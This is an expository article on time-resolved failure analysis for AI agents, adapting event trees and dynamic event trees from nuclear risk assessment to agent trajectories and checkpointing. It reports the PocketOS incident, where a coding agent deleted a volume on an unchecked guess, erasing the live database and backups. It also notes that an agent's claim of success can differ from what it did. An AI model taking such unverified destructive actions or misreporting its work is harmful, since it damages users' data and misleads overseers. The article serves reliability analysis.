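# Time-resolved failure analysis of AI agents: how failures unfold through sequences of actions

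## Agents, action sequences and ordinary event trees

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by choosing actions one at a time and observing their results. Agents write software, book flights and administer servers, and a single request can lead to hundreds of actions. When a run fails, the cause often occurs many actions before anyone notices a problem. Time-resolved failure analysis is a family of methods for tracing a failure backward and forward through the sequence of actions, to find where it began and the last point at which the agent could still have recovered. Engineers first used the oldest of these methods on a large scale in the 1970s, to estimate the probability of reactor accidents that had never happened.

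### How an agent runs

Most current agents consist of a large language model and a program around it, the harness. The model only takes in and produces text, so the harness has to access files and websites for it. Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) describes how the two interact in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model receives this prompt as a series of tokens (integers that stand for pieces of text) and samples new tokens, which form either a final message or a tool call, such as a request to run a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model makes a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the call and its result to the end of the prompt, and queries the model again. This cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool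 call.

The environment is everything the agent acts on and gets responses from: files, websites, other programs, people. A step is one action of the agent together with the response it gets. A trajectory is the full record of one run, made of the agent's outputs, its actions and the environment's responses, in order. (Usage varies. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" as the same thing, and a "turn" of conversation in Codex can contain many steps.)

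Let hₜ be the record after t steps. The model draws the next action, aₜ₊₁, from a probability distribution that depends on hₜ. The environment returns a response, rₜ₊₁, and the harness adds both to the record to make hₜ₊₁. The probability of a whole trajectory is a product with two factors for every step: the probability of the action given the record so far, and the probability of the response given the record and the action. The response can also depend on facts that are not in the record, such as whether last night's backup ran, and the second factor does not show this dependence.

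Codex sends the entire history with every query, so the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. At step 4, the model reads whatever it wrote at step 3, right or wrong, and it probably still does at step 40, so an early error can affect everything after it. The exception is when the history grows too long and Codex replaces it with a condensed one. Because the model's outputs are sampled, the same history can lead to different actions on different occasions, and a task has a success rate rather than a fixed result. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

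### Mistakes, failed runs and harms

People use the word "failure" for at least three things. A mistake is a single step at which the agent did something wrong, given what it knew or could have checked at that moment. A failed run is a whole trajectory that ended without meeting the criterion for success, and "failure" without qualification means a failed run. A harm is damage in the world. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, distinguish harm in this sense from a hazard, which is only a source of risk.

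Any of these can occur without the others. An agent that opens the wrong file and closes it again has made a mistake, but the run may well succeed. A run can also fail through no fault of the agent, as happened in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, where some instructions didn't specify where to save a script but the tests checked only one location. The criterion can also be wrong. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the user a better result, but the test counted the run as failed. An agent's report can also differ from what it has done. It may write "Your flight has been booked" in the transcript, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

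In April 2026 all three came together at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, a coding agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, a copy for testing, and did not check. That was the mistake. The call erased the live database, and the backups with it. The harm fell on the rental firms and their customers: the newest usable backup was three months old, and the company had to rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* puts much of the weight on the infrastructure, since the access token had far broader permissions than its purpose required and the cloud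 provider asked for no confirmation. The same guess on a better-protected system would have cost very little. (The story of the guess itself rests on an explanation that the model wrote afterwards, which is weaker evidence than a log of the call.)

### What a pass-or-fail score leaves out

Suppose an agent has ten steps to repair a bug in how a program prints dates. In one run, it opens the wrong file at step 2 and spends the remaining steps changing code that was already correct. In another, it finds and fixes the bug, then overwrites the fix with an old version at step 10. Both runs score 0, though the first agent needed to read the bug report better and the second needed only to check its work once more before stopping. In a third run, the agent opens the same wrong file at step 2, but at step 5 it notices that the test output has not changed, goes back, and finishes in time. This run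 scores 1, the same as a run without the mistake.

In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) measured how often coding agents produce runs like the recovered one. They used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues where the score depends on whether the final code passes the tests. For each task, they merged several passing runs into a branching graph of known solutions. They then scored every run on how well it matched the graph and on whether it moved in a sensible order from exploring to editing to testing. They excluded each run from the graph used to score it. Of 1,136 passing runs, they classed 122 (10.7%) as "Lucky Passes", which involved blind retries, cycles of breaking and repairing code, missing checks or steps in a muddled order. They classed only 229 as ideal. The score also separates failed runs that came fairly close to a known solution from those that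 were off track.

The 10.7% figure depends on a cutoff that Sahoo and colleagues took from a pilot set of 278 runs. But they applied the same cutoff to all eight models, and the share of lucky passes still ranged from 0.5% to 23.2%. Some models moved by as many as five places when they were ranked by process quality instead of pass rate.

Early errors are common in unsafe runs too. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), the first unsafe behavior came within the model's first two turns in 93 (54.7%) of the 170 test episodes that an automated judge had labeled unsafe. The first visible misstep need not be the cause, however. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that an early reasoning error may show only later, as a tool call that fails for no obvious reason. Retries can also hide the error altogether. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a language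 model acting as judge could not find such errors from the request and the final reply alone, but the same model could when instructed to check each step. Noticing an error somewhere in the record is still easier than failure attribution, which means identifying the step that caused the run to fail.

### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree is a diagram that starts from one event and splits at each later event into that event's possible outcomes, each with a probability. A fault tree instead starts from an unwanted outcome and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it, joining them with AND and OR.

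Both tools became prominent through a study of American nuclear power plants that Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed from 1972. The final report, *Reactor Safety Study* (US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1975), credits the methods to the Defense Department and NASA. About 50 commercial reactors of the relevant kind were running, and none had ever had an accident with a significant release of radioactivity, so Rasmussen's team could not estimate the probability of a meltdown by counting accidents. Instead, they calculated it from the probabilities of smaller events that did have data, such as faults in pumps and valves or errors by operators.

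The appendix on method, NRC's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), shows how to draw such a tree for a broken coolant pipe. Five safety functions follow the break in roughly chronological order: shutting down the reactor, cooling the core, removing radioactivity from the air inside the containment building, removing heat from the building, and keeping the building intact. At each function, the line splits upward for success and downward for failure. Five splits give 2⁵ = 32 paths, each a possible accident sequence.

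Many such paths make no physical sense. The appendix's next version leaves out shutdown and divides core cooling into an early and a late phase, which again gives 32 paths. If early cooling fails, the core melts whether or not late cooling works, so the tree doesn't need to branch on late cooling after that failure. Pruning like this cut the 32 paths to 12. The engineers then added a thirteenth for a loss of electric power, because cooling and the removal of heat and radioactivity all depended on electricity.

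The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it. This rule is exact if each probability is conditional on everything earlier in the path. For three events A, B and C, the product is P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B). NRC warned that a tree's form "does not imply independence among failure events". The fault trees supplied the probabilities for the branches. To find how often a cooling system fails, for example, an analyst lists the component faults and human errors that could disable it and combines their known rates.

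The study's final estimate of the chance of core melt was about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 per year for the 100 reactors that planners expected by about 1980. NRC conceded that no one could prove the study had covered every accident sequence, though it thought an important omission unlikely. Critics still attacked the calculations. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history, says the executive summary presented its very low probabilities with a confidence that hid their uncertainty. The outside review committee, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, praised the methodology.

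Event trees descend from the decision trees of business analysis. Reactor engineers changed the name because a plant's safety systems are largely automatic and an accident involves few decisions. In an event tree for an AI agent, many of the splits are again decisions, now sampled from a model.

Researchers have recently proposed both event trees and fault trees for risks from AI. Touzet and colleagues sketch an event tree that begins with the release of a model able to write convincing phishing schemes, then branches on whether attackers adapt it, whether existing defenses detect the attack and whether it reaches critical infrastructure. Their fault tree works back from a destabilized election. They also criticize published efforts to quantify AI risk for tending to neglect dependencies between events. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Open Problems in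 AI Risk Modeling*. The classical methods assume that analysts can name the ways a system fails in advance, and language models in open-ended environments fit that assumption poorly. These proposals mostly concern harm to society at large. A single run of one agent on one task is much narrower in scope, so it is at least easier to start listing what can go wrong.

### An invented example: clearing disk space

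The following case and its numbers are invented. An agent must free disk space on a server. It reads a listing that shows which files are in use, picks some that nobody seems to need, and deletes them. In 5% of runs, the listing is out of date and marks a file as unused when it is in use. The agent can still catch this by rechecking the file just before deletion, but it fails to do so with an average probability of 0.3. If the file is deleted, a backup can still prevent permanent loss, but the backup fails with an average probability of 0.275.

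The event tree starts with the out-of-date listing. Two yes-or-no questions would give four paths, but there are only three here, because if the agent rechecks, it deletes nothing that anyone needs and the backup does not matter.

| After an out-of-date listing | Calculation | Probability per run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent rechecks | 0.05 × 0.7 | 0.0350 | No needed file deleted |
| No recheck, backup works | 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.725 | 0.0109 | File deleted, then restored |
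| No recheck, backup fails | 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.275 | 0.0041 | File lost for good |

In the ordinary event tree, the probability of a permanent loss is thus about 0.0041 per run, or one run in 242. The agent deletes a needed file without rechecking in 1.5% of runs, so a score based only on whether the needed files exist after any restoration would miss nearly three quarters of those mistakes. A fault tree for the same loss would have the loss at the top, with an AND gate joining the old listing, the missing recheck and the failed backup. Under the failed backup, an OR gate would join its possible causes: no recent copy, a damaged copy, or a copy on the disk that the agent has just cleared.

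Both 0.3 and 0.275 are averages over all runs with an out-of-date listing, so multiplying them assumes that the missing recheck and the failed backup are independent. The last branch should instead use the probability that the backup fails in runs where the agent did not recheck, which may differ from the average. For example, an overloaded server might cause both the recheck to time out and the backup to fail. If the two averages stay fixed, the true probability of loss could be anywhere from zero, if the two failures never coincide, to 0.05 × 0.275 = 0.01375, if the agent always omits the recheck when the backup is going to fail. The upper end is more than three times the probability calculated from the tree.

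At PocketOS the dependence was about as strong as it can be. The backups sat on the same volume as the live data, so one call deleted both, and no average failure rate for backups would have predicted that loss. An analyst who knows of such a link can put the right conditional probability into an ordinary tree, much as the reactor engineers gave electric power its own branch. For links that nobody has thought of, or that build up during the run, analysts usually use a dynamic event tree, in which a running simulator creates the branches.

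## Dynamic event trees: letting a simulator decide where the tree branches

In a dynamic event tree, the analyst writes branching conditions, which are rules for when a run must split into several, based on the simulated system's state. The simulator determines when and in what order those conditions arise, so the analyst no longer draws the sequences of events.

In an ordinary tree, the analyst fixes the order of events beforehand, and the tree does not record when they happen. Sandia National Laboratories' *Dynamic Event Tree Branching* lists both as limitations, along with the difficulty of handling loops, in which a system moves back and forth between the same states. Reactor engineers faced all three problems with hydrogen. An overheating core produces hydrogen, which can burn in the containment building at several points in one accident, and each burn leaves less gas for later ones.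 *Dynamic generation of accident progression event trees* (Hakobyan, Aldemir and colleagues, 2008) reports that analysts handled this by asking the same question at several stages of a very large tree and adding up estimated pressure rises, largely by judgment. The work could involve hundreds of manual simulations and take a year or more for a single initiating event.

### The algorithm

A program called a driver controls the simulator. *Conditional Tree Reduction in the ADAPT Framework* (Jankovsky, Denman and Aldemir) lists three things the simulator must be able to do: stop when it reaches a branching condition, indicate which condition stopped it, and restart from that point with changed parameters. The driver builds the tree as follows.

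1. Start the simulator at the initiating event and give this first branch a probability of 1, or the event's own probability.
2. Run the simulator until it reaches a branching condition, a final state such as a ruptured containment, or the end of the simulated period.
3. At a branching condition, save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the state from which a run can restart.
4. List the possible outcomes and assign each a probability, given the state at that moment. These probabilities must add up to 1.
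5. Multiply each outcome's probability by the probability of the branch so far, and drop any new branch that falls below a chosen cutoff.
6. Put the remaining branches in a queue. Restart the simulator from the checkpoint once for each of them, with the outcome imposed (a valve stuck open, say), and return to step 2.
7. When the queue is empty, group the end states by result and add up the probabilities in each group.

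Suppose a path passes through n branching points, with state sₖ at the k-th point and outcome bₖ there. Its probability is

P(path) = p(b₁ given s₁) × p(b₂ given s₂) × … × p(bₙ given sₙ).

This is the same product rule as in an ordinary tree. But sₖ results from everything that has happened on the path so far, so each factor can depend on the whole history, as long as the simulator represents the relevant part of it. The method also saves computing time, because when paths share a beginning, the simulator runs it only once.

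Some failures have no natural moment at which to split the run. A hot pipe under pressure weakens gradually, and nobody can say exactly when it will burst. Hakobyan and colleagues used a measure of accumulated damage, R, for which a standard formula predicts rupture at R = 1. Laboratory data scatter around this prediction, so they treated the value of R at rupture as random, with a lognormal distribution whose median is 1. They then chose the five values of R with cumulative probabilities of 0.05, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.95.

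The first point is at R = 0.518, where the run splits into one branch in which the pipe bursts (probability 0.05) and one in which it holds (0.95). The second is at R = 0.764. A pipe that reaches this point has survived the first, so its probability of bursting here is (0.25 − 0.05) / 0.95, or about 0.21. In general, if Fₖ is the cumulative probability at point k, the probability of bursting there is (Fₖ − Fₖ₋₁) / (1 − Fₖ₋₁), which gives 0.33, 0.5 and 0.8 for the last three points. If analysts later revise the distribution, they can recalculate these probabilities without running the simulator again.

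### The disk-space example with timing

In the invented disk-space case, the ordinary tree put the probability of a permanent loss at about 0.0041 per run. Suppose a simulator also tracks how busy the server is. Half of the out-of-date listings arrive early in the run, when the server is quiet. The agent then fails to recheck the file with probability 0.1, and the backup fails with probability 0.05. The other half arrive late, when the server is overloaded, and both probabilities are 0.5. The two failure probabilities still average 0.3 and 0.275, as before.

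The run splits when an out-of-date listing arrives, when the agent is about to delete the file, and if the file is gone and someone needs the backup. At each of these points, the driver reads the server's load from the simulator and uses the probability for that load.

| Listing arrives | What follows | Calculation | Probability per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Agent rechecks | 0.025 × 0.9 | 0.0225 |
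| Early | No recheck, backup works | 0.025 × 0.1 × 0.95 | 0.0024 |
| Early | No recheck, backup fails | 0.025 × 0.1 × 0.05 | 0.0001 |
| Late | Agent rechecks | 0.025 × 0.5 | 0.0125 |
| Late | No recheck, backup works | 0.025 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.0063 |
| Late | No recheck, backup fails | 0.025 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.0063 |

The probability of a permanent loss is now 0.05 × (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 0.0064. That is one run in 157 instead of one in 242, and 98% of the losses follow a late listing.

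The agent still deletes a needed file without rechecking in 1.5% of runs. But these deletions now happen mostly when the server is overloaded, so the backup fails after 42.5% of them instead of 27.5%. With the dynamic tree, the 42.5% follows from the separate effects of load on the recheck and on the backup, so nobody has to work out the link between the two in advance. However, branch probabilities can depend on load only if someone includes it in the simulator.

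### How the tree grows and what pruning removes

Jankovsky and colleagues point out that a two-way split that occurs once on every path doubles the number of end states. Ten such splits give 1,024 end states, and twenty give more than a million. Growth is slower if a failure can happen only once, but there are still many possible histories because the failure can happen at different times. *A Visualization Technique for Dynamic Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, by O'Leary, Das and colleagues, uses a standard test problem, a heated water tank with three valves. Each valve can stick open or closed, at most one valve fails per time step, and no valve recovers. The first point in the tree therefore has seven branches, six for failures and one for no failure. Over 40 time steps, this allows 493,201 different histories if all of them run to the end. O'Leary and colleagues sampled about 5,500 of them,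 which still produced some 82,000 points in the tree, and estimated the probability of a tank failure at about 0.0054.

Reactor trees are larger, and every branch takes far longer to simulate. *Recent Analysis and Capability Enhancements to the ADAPT Dynamic Event Tree Driver*, by Jankovsky, Denman and Aldemir, describes a tree that had 480,301 known branches when the driver had finished 217,365 of them. The remaining work is hard to estimate from the number of known branches, since new ones appear as the simulations advance. Only about 200 branches had reached the end of the simulated day, while tens of thousands had not got past the first 2,000 seconds. Completing 66,076 branch runs took 27.5 days on a local cluster and 4.7 days with access to supercomputers.

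Pruning keeps the tree manageable but introduces an error, which analysts can bound by recording D, the total probability of the dropped branches. If P is the probability of a loss on the remaining paths, the true probability of a loss, within the model, lies between P and P + D. In the disk-space example, a cutoff of 0.001 removes only the early loss, which has a probability of 0.000125, and the estimate falls from 0.0064 to 0.00625.

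A cutoff of 0.01 is much worse. It removes the early branch without a recheck (0.0025) and then both branches that follow a late deletion (0.00625 each). The tree now contains no losses, but D is 0.015, and the resulting upper bound of 0.015 shows that the estimate of zero is unreliable. Many tiny branches can also add up. A million dropped paths with a probability of 10⁻⁹ each have a total probability of 0.001.

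Cutoffs are a particular problem when the analyst is interested in rare paths. The first paper by Jankovsky and colleagues includes a small tree, with 151 branches and 120 end states, for an accident in which high-pressure water enters a low-pressure system. They selected the paths on which pressure fell below a set level within the first hour. This left 36 branches and 24 end states, whose total probability was only 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹, given the initiating event. A cutoff of 10⁻¹⁰ would have removed all 24 end states. Selecting paths after the simulation avoids this, but the analyst has to simulate the whole tree first. Other methods merge similar branches as the tree grows or direct more of the sampling toward rare failures.

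### The main tools and a station blackout

Researchers began writing software for dynamic event trees in the mid-1980s. An early program, DYLAM, came from the European research center at Ispra, Italy. Much of the work now uses four later tools: ADAPT, MCDET, RAVEN and ADS-IDAC. They share many features but differ in how they model chance and human behavior.

ADAPT, which Sandia and Ohio State University developed together, works with any simulator that can stop and restart as described above. It divides continuous quantities into fixed points, as with the pipe. MCDET, from the German reactor safety organization GRS, instead draws random values for the continuous quantities, builds a complete tree for each draw, and averages the results over many trees. This avoids choosing points by hand, but changing the distributions requires new simulations. RAVEN comes from Idaho National Laboratory,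 and the French utility EDF also works with it. Its developers have connected it to surrogate models, which are fast approximations of a slow simulator. ADS-IDAC adds a model of the people in the control room.

Hakobyan and colleagues tested ADAPT on a simulated station blackout, in which a reactor loses all outside and emergency electric power. In their simulation, the pumps that feed water to the steam generators had also failed. As the reactor overheats, any of three parts may burst first: the hot leg (a main coolant pipe), the surge line (a pipe that branches off it) or the thin tubes inside the steam generators. If either pipe bursts first, the pressure in the cooling system drops and the tubes survive. If the tubes burst first, radioactive material can bypass the containment and escape.

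In a single deterministic simulation, the surge line reaches R = 1 first, so the tubes never burst. Until R is about 0.6, however, the tubes are closer to failure than either pipe, so a tree that branches at R = 0.518 includes some paths on which the tubes burst first. ADAPT calculated a total probability of 0.3% for these paths, or 1.5% among the cases with core damage.

The dynamic tree gave a lower risk from hydrogen burns than the older method. That method added up pressure rises and would have given 5.5 bar after a burn, with roughly a 5% chance that the containment would fail. The simulator calculated a peak of 4 bar, at which failure was very unlikely. The containment was most likely to fail from a slow build-up of pressure about ten hours or more into the accident, with a probability of 2.8%.

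Without pruning, the full tree had about 600 scenarios and took about 15 days to run on 32 processors. Some simulations crashed, and an analyst had to examine each crash to judge how it affected the results. Hakobyan and colleagues do not offer the 0.3% as an estimate for any real plant. Five points are a coarse substitute for a continuous curve, and the researchers thought the judgment behind the curves was an even larger source of uncertainty.

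### ADS-IDAC: a tree with a decision-maker in it

Unlike a valve, an operator or an AI agent interprets its situation. The closest precedent for a dynamic event tree that contains a decision-maker is ADS-IDAC (Accident Dynamics Simulator with Information, Decision and Action in a Crew context).

Diaconeasa and Mosleh (2018) describe its parts in *Discrete Dynamic Event Tree Uncertainty Quantification*. One module simulates the physics of the plant and another the failures of its equipment. A third simulates the control panel, where the crew gets its information, so the simulated operators can believe something false about the plant if an indicator fails. The operators assess the situation from what they perceive, choose goals and strategies, and settle conflicts between them. A newer reasoning module gives them limited attention and lets them piece together a diagnosis from separate clues.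 A scheduler coordinates the modules and splits the run according to a fairly small set of general rules. The probability of a sequence is again the product of the conditional probabilities along it, now including those of the crew's decisions.

The test case was designed to mislead the crew. A steam generator tube ruptures at the same moment as a main steam line breaks. The steam line break dominates the early symptoms, and the radiation indicators, which would reveal the ruptured tube, fail. In an ordinary tube rupture, crews should find the right procedure at step 19 of their initial procedure. Here they must either diagnose the rupture from their own knowledge or continue to step 21, where the water level reveals it. The simulated probability that the crew fails to isolate the damaged steam generator was 12.18%, with a 5th-to-95th percentile range of 10.45% to 17.31%.

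Real crews had faced the same scenario in a research simulator at Halden in Norway, and Diaconeasa and Mosleh report that their estimate falls within the band from that study. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it concerns one human failure in one scenario, and only one of the real crews followed the sequence that Diaconeasa and Mosleh quantified. They also took the variance for their uncertainty range from the Halden study, so the comparison tests only the simulation's central estimate.

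In *Dynamic PRA for Nuclear Power Plants*, Siu explains why nuclear engineers wanted to simulate crews. (PRA is probabilistic risk assessment, the field that grew out of the reactor study of 1975.) In all three major nuclear power accidents, operators took an action that made things worse. At Three Mile Island they reduced the flow of emergency water, at Chernobyl they disabled an automatic shutdown signal, and at Fukushima they isolated a passive cooling system. Conventional methods have trouble with such actions because an operator's reasons depend on what the plant is doing at the time. Siu also describes a 1985 incident at the Davis-Besse plant in which operators did not start an emergency cooling method that their procedures called for. They were reluctant to contaminate the containment and believed they could restore the normal water supply in time, which they did. A tree that treats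 every departure from procedure as a failure would have misclassified that decision.

An AI agent raises many of the same issues. It may act on a stale listing much as a crew acts on a broken indicator. But analysts wrote the operators in ADS-IDAC as a program that stores beliefs and goals as explicit variables, which a driver can save and a branching rule can refer to. A language model has no explicit list of beliefs, so an analyst must either base the branching rules on what the agent writes and does or find a way to read its internal state.

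### Working backward from a collision

All of these tools simulate forward from an initiating event, and most of the paths end safely. The Backtracking Process Algorithm starts from the unwanted outcome, as a fault tree does, but follows the system's dynamics backward through time. *Identification of Risk Significant Automotive Scenarios Under Hardware Failures* (Hejase, Kurt and colleagues, 2018) applied it to a self-driving car with a faulty brake.

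The algorithm first divides the possible states of the system into cells. Hejase and colleagues described the car by six continuous quantities, including its speed and position, and by the condition of the brake. They split speed into five intervals and position along the road into 150 intervals of 4 meters, and left the other four quantities undivided. The brake could be normal, have a minor fault and deliver half the requested force, or have a major fault and deliver a quarter. This gives 5 × 150 × 3 = 2,250 cells.

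Next, a simulator produces a map of transitions between cells. It runs for one time step, here two thirds of a second, from several sample points in each cell. If 30% of a cell's points end up in a particular other cell, the probability of that movement is 0.3. The algorithm multiplies this by the probability that the brake changes from one condition to another during the step. It then works backward from the collision, finding every cell that can lead there in one step, then every cell that can lead to those, and so on to a chosen depth. It drops paths whose probability falls below a cutoff.

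In the test case, a stationary vehicle stood 500 meters down a road with a speed limit of 15 meters per second. The car was to brake gently within 20 meters of it and hard within 10. A search two steps deep, with a probability cutoff of 10⁻⁸, found several paths to a collision. One path starts with the car 8 to 12 meters away and its brake working normally. The brake develops a minor fault during the next step (probability 2 × 10⁻⁷), and the car then hits the vehicle with probability 0.5. Hejase and colleagues changed the rules so that gentle braking began at 30 meters and hard braking at 15. A search three steps deep then found no collision paths above the cutoff.

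The probabilities appear to contain a unit error. The source for the brake faults gives a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, but the calculation uses the same number for each step of two thirds of a second. The correct figure would be about 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹ per step, which would have put every path on which a working brake fails below the cutoff of 10⁻⁸ even before the redesign. An empty tree means only that no path exceeded the cutoff. The comparison between the two designs still has some value as a ranking because both used the same figure, and Hejase and colleagues present the probabilities as a way to rank scenarios.

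The algorithm also assumes that the next transition depends only on the current cell. Analysts can relax this assumption by adding variables that record the relevant history. A few such variables may be enough for a car, but a language model's next action can depend on any part of a long transcript, and there is no obvious way to group transcripts with similar futures into a few thousand cells.

### Why static trees are still the standard

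Siu used to research dynamic methods and still supports them. In an undated draft that cites work up to 2018, Siu wrote that, as far as Siu knew, no current decision about an American nuclear plant relied on the newer dynamic tools. The greatest obstacle was perhaps the success of ordinary event trees and fault trees, which already had models, software, standards and trained staff. Developers had to show that a dynamic tree would add enough to justify its cost. Sponsors hesitated to fund large applications without that proof, so developers produced small academic demonstrations, which did little to persuade sponsors.

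Siu thought wider acceptance was inevitable but expected it to take several years. It had not arrived by July 2026. Thibeault, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Visualization of Dynamic Probabilistic Risk Assessment Simulations for Risk Insight Extraction*, report that adoption in the nuclear industry remains limited and that regulators still base risk-informed decisions on static trees. They attribute much of this to the volume of output. Their example, a sudden rise in power in a sodium-cooled reactor, has 2,052 scenarios, each with 106 physical quantities recorded over time. They are preparing the data for neural networks that could compress it into something an analyst can examine.

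Siu advised reviewers "to be wary of assuming that detail ensures accuracy". A detailed simulator has many inputs, and analysts should give a wide range of values to any input they know little about. Some of those values may lie outside the range in which the simulator's equations hold. The simulator's parts can also be inconsistent with each other if some are cruder than others. In one early study, a crude model of the plant's physics behaved in ways that did not fit the crew's procedures, which were based on more realistic physics.

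A simulator that leaves out a mechanism will underestimate the risk. Siu gives the example of a worker who stepped on a gas line to reach something higher up, broke the line and caused an explosion. A physical model could represent the load on the pipe, but only if someone had thought to include a person standing on it. Failure rates from past incidents count such events whether or not anyone understands them. An ordinary tree with good data can therefore be more accurate than a dynamic tree with a detailed but incomplete simulator. Siu's case for the dynamic method is strongest where timing links several failures, as in the disk-space example.

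### What carries over to AI agents

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems can generate new failure paths that standard event-sequence diagrams do not contain. It compares the problem to assessing a control system "whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation". An ordinary event tree assigns no probability to a path it does not list.

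A dynamic tree answers part of this objection. The analyst has to list branching conditions but not whole sequences, and the simulator can combine the conditions in an unforeseen order. If the real agent runs inside the simulation, it can also take actions that nobody listed. However, an unexpected action does not trigger a split unless a rule covers it, so the tree may contain the action on one path without estimating how often it happens. The simulated environment must also respond to the action as the real one would. At PocketOS, for example, deleting one volume also deleted the backups. A test environment that kept its backups elsewhere would have shown a recoverable mistake, no matter how many branches the driver created.

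Current models of AI risk mostly do not attempt any of this. Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop of 22 experts, which found that most of these models are static, with one likely attack path and a fixed set of defenses. An attack can last for days or weeks while both sides adapt, and both sides' methods change from month to month. Jackson and colleagues consider it technically feasible to add time and feedback to the models, but a lot of work. Every new parameter needs an estimate, and the number of possible correlations grows faster than the number of parameters. For example, 5 parameters form 10 pairs, and 10 form 45. They also warn that finer detail can give a false sense of accuracy where data are scarce. A less demanding alternative is to keep the models static and replace them often, though workshop participants doubted that the field has the resources to keep up.

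This argument is weaker for a single agent working on a single task. Many of the probabilities in a model of cyberattacks on society have to come from experts. With one agent, the environment can be real software on an isolated machine, and analysts can measure how often the agent omits a recheck by restarting it many times from the same point. The quality of that measurement depends on how accurately each restart reproduces the original state, and what the saved copy has to contain is less obvious for an AI agent than for a reactor simulator.

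## Saving and restarting an agent: what belongs to its state

Jankovsky and colleagues require a simulator to stop at a branching condition, indicate which one it was, and restart from there with changed inputs. For an AI agent, each requirement is harder to meet than the one before.

Stopping an agent is fairly easy because the harness sits between the model and everything else, so it can hold back a tool call, such as a deletion, for as long as the analyst likes. Programs the agent has started may keep running in the meantime, so the harness has to freeze them too. It has no such control over a live website or a customer who is waiting for a reply.

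The harness can easily detect when a rule's condition is met if the condition concerns an action or the environment, such as whether the next command deletes a file or whether the server is overloaded. A rule such as "split when the agent wrongly believes that the listing is current" is harder to apply, because a language model has no explicit list of beliefs to check.

An analyst can easily change an input by editing a tool result or substituting a different action. Restarting the agent causes the most trouble, because everything else must stay as it was and the agent's state is spread over a model server, a harness, a test machine and often other companies' computers.

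### The Markov property

State is all the information about agent and environment that affects what can happen next and how likely it is. The Markov property makes this precise. Let sₜ be the state after t steps. For any future event F, such as the loss of a file,

P(F given sₜ) = P(F given sₜ and everything that happened before).

Once we know an agent's state, its history adds nothing to our predictions of what happens next. If runs with the same recorded state fail at different rates depending on their histories, the record is missing something. A transcript usually fails this test because it leaves out facts such as whether last night's backup ran.

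For the language model alone, the context (the text that the harness sends with each call) comes close to a complete state. An early mistake can affect later steps only through text still in the context, notes in a memory file, or changes made to the environment. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) defines the state of the whole system as the user's goal, the conversation history, memory and retrieved material, the available tools, and the environment. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) adds process state, which includes open files and the current position of any random-number generator.

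### Which parts can an analyst save?

The answer depends partly on who runs the model. A customer who reaches it over the internet lacks several things that the provider has.

| Component | Team running its own model | Customer of a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and model version | Can save | Can request a version but not copy it |
| Visible context and sampling settings | Can save | Can save |
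| Hidden reasoning | Can save | Often gets only a summary |
| Position in the random sequence | Can save | Can submit a seed at best |
| Memory | Can save | Can save the harness's part, not the provider's |
| Files and processes on the test machine | Can save | Can save |
| Steps, tokens and time remaining | Can save | Can save |
| Data held by outside services | Needs the service's help or a way to undo changes | Same |
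| What other people have read or done | Cannot restore | Cannot restore |

A provider can change the model or the software around it without changing the name that customers use. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI warns that identical requests can produce slightly different outputs over time, and that OpenAI offers an identifier called a system fingerprint to help track such changes. A customer might use the fingerprint to notice that the system has changed, but could not use it to restore the old one.

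Hidden reasoning matters if it is still in the model's context at the next call, because restarting from the visible text alone would then give the model a different input from the original. The server's cache of intermediate results matters less, because the server can recompute it from the context, apart from small rounding differences.

An agent's state also includes counters, such as the number of steps it has left, which are easy to forget. An agent with 5 steps left is less likely to succeed than one with 50, even if everything else is equal. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) tests agents in conversations with simulated users. Its snapshots include running totals of tokens, the agent's notes, the tools' database and the simulated user's internal state.

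No such file exists for a real user. Once an agent has sent an email, the analyst can delete the sender's copy or send a correction, but the recipient has still read it, and no one, including the provider, can restore that part of the state. Branches that start before the email therefore need a simulated recipient. Otherwise, each new branch would email a person who remembers the previous one.

### Tools for saving the environment

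Copying an agent's files is not enough when running programs hold data in memory. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had this problem with AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They restored its databases by copying the files back, but the software kept using old copies in memory and raised no error. They found the problem only by comparing the restored contents with the saved ones.

Several recent tools therefore save files and processes together. *DeltaBox* (2026) stores only what has changed since the last checkpoint. It freezes the current layer of files and puts a new one on top, and it restores programs by copying a frozen template process. Creating a checkpoint takes about 11 milliseconds and restoring one takes about 2, whereas methods that copy everything take hundreds of milliseconds or seconds. At these speeds, an analyst could save a checkpoint after every step of a long run.

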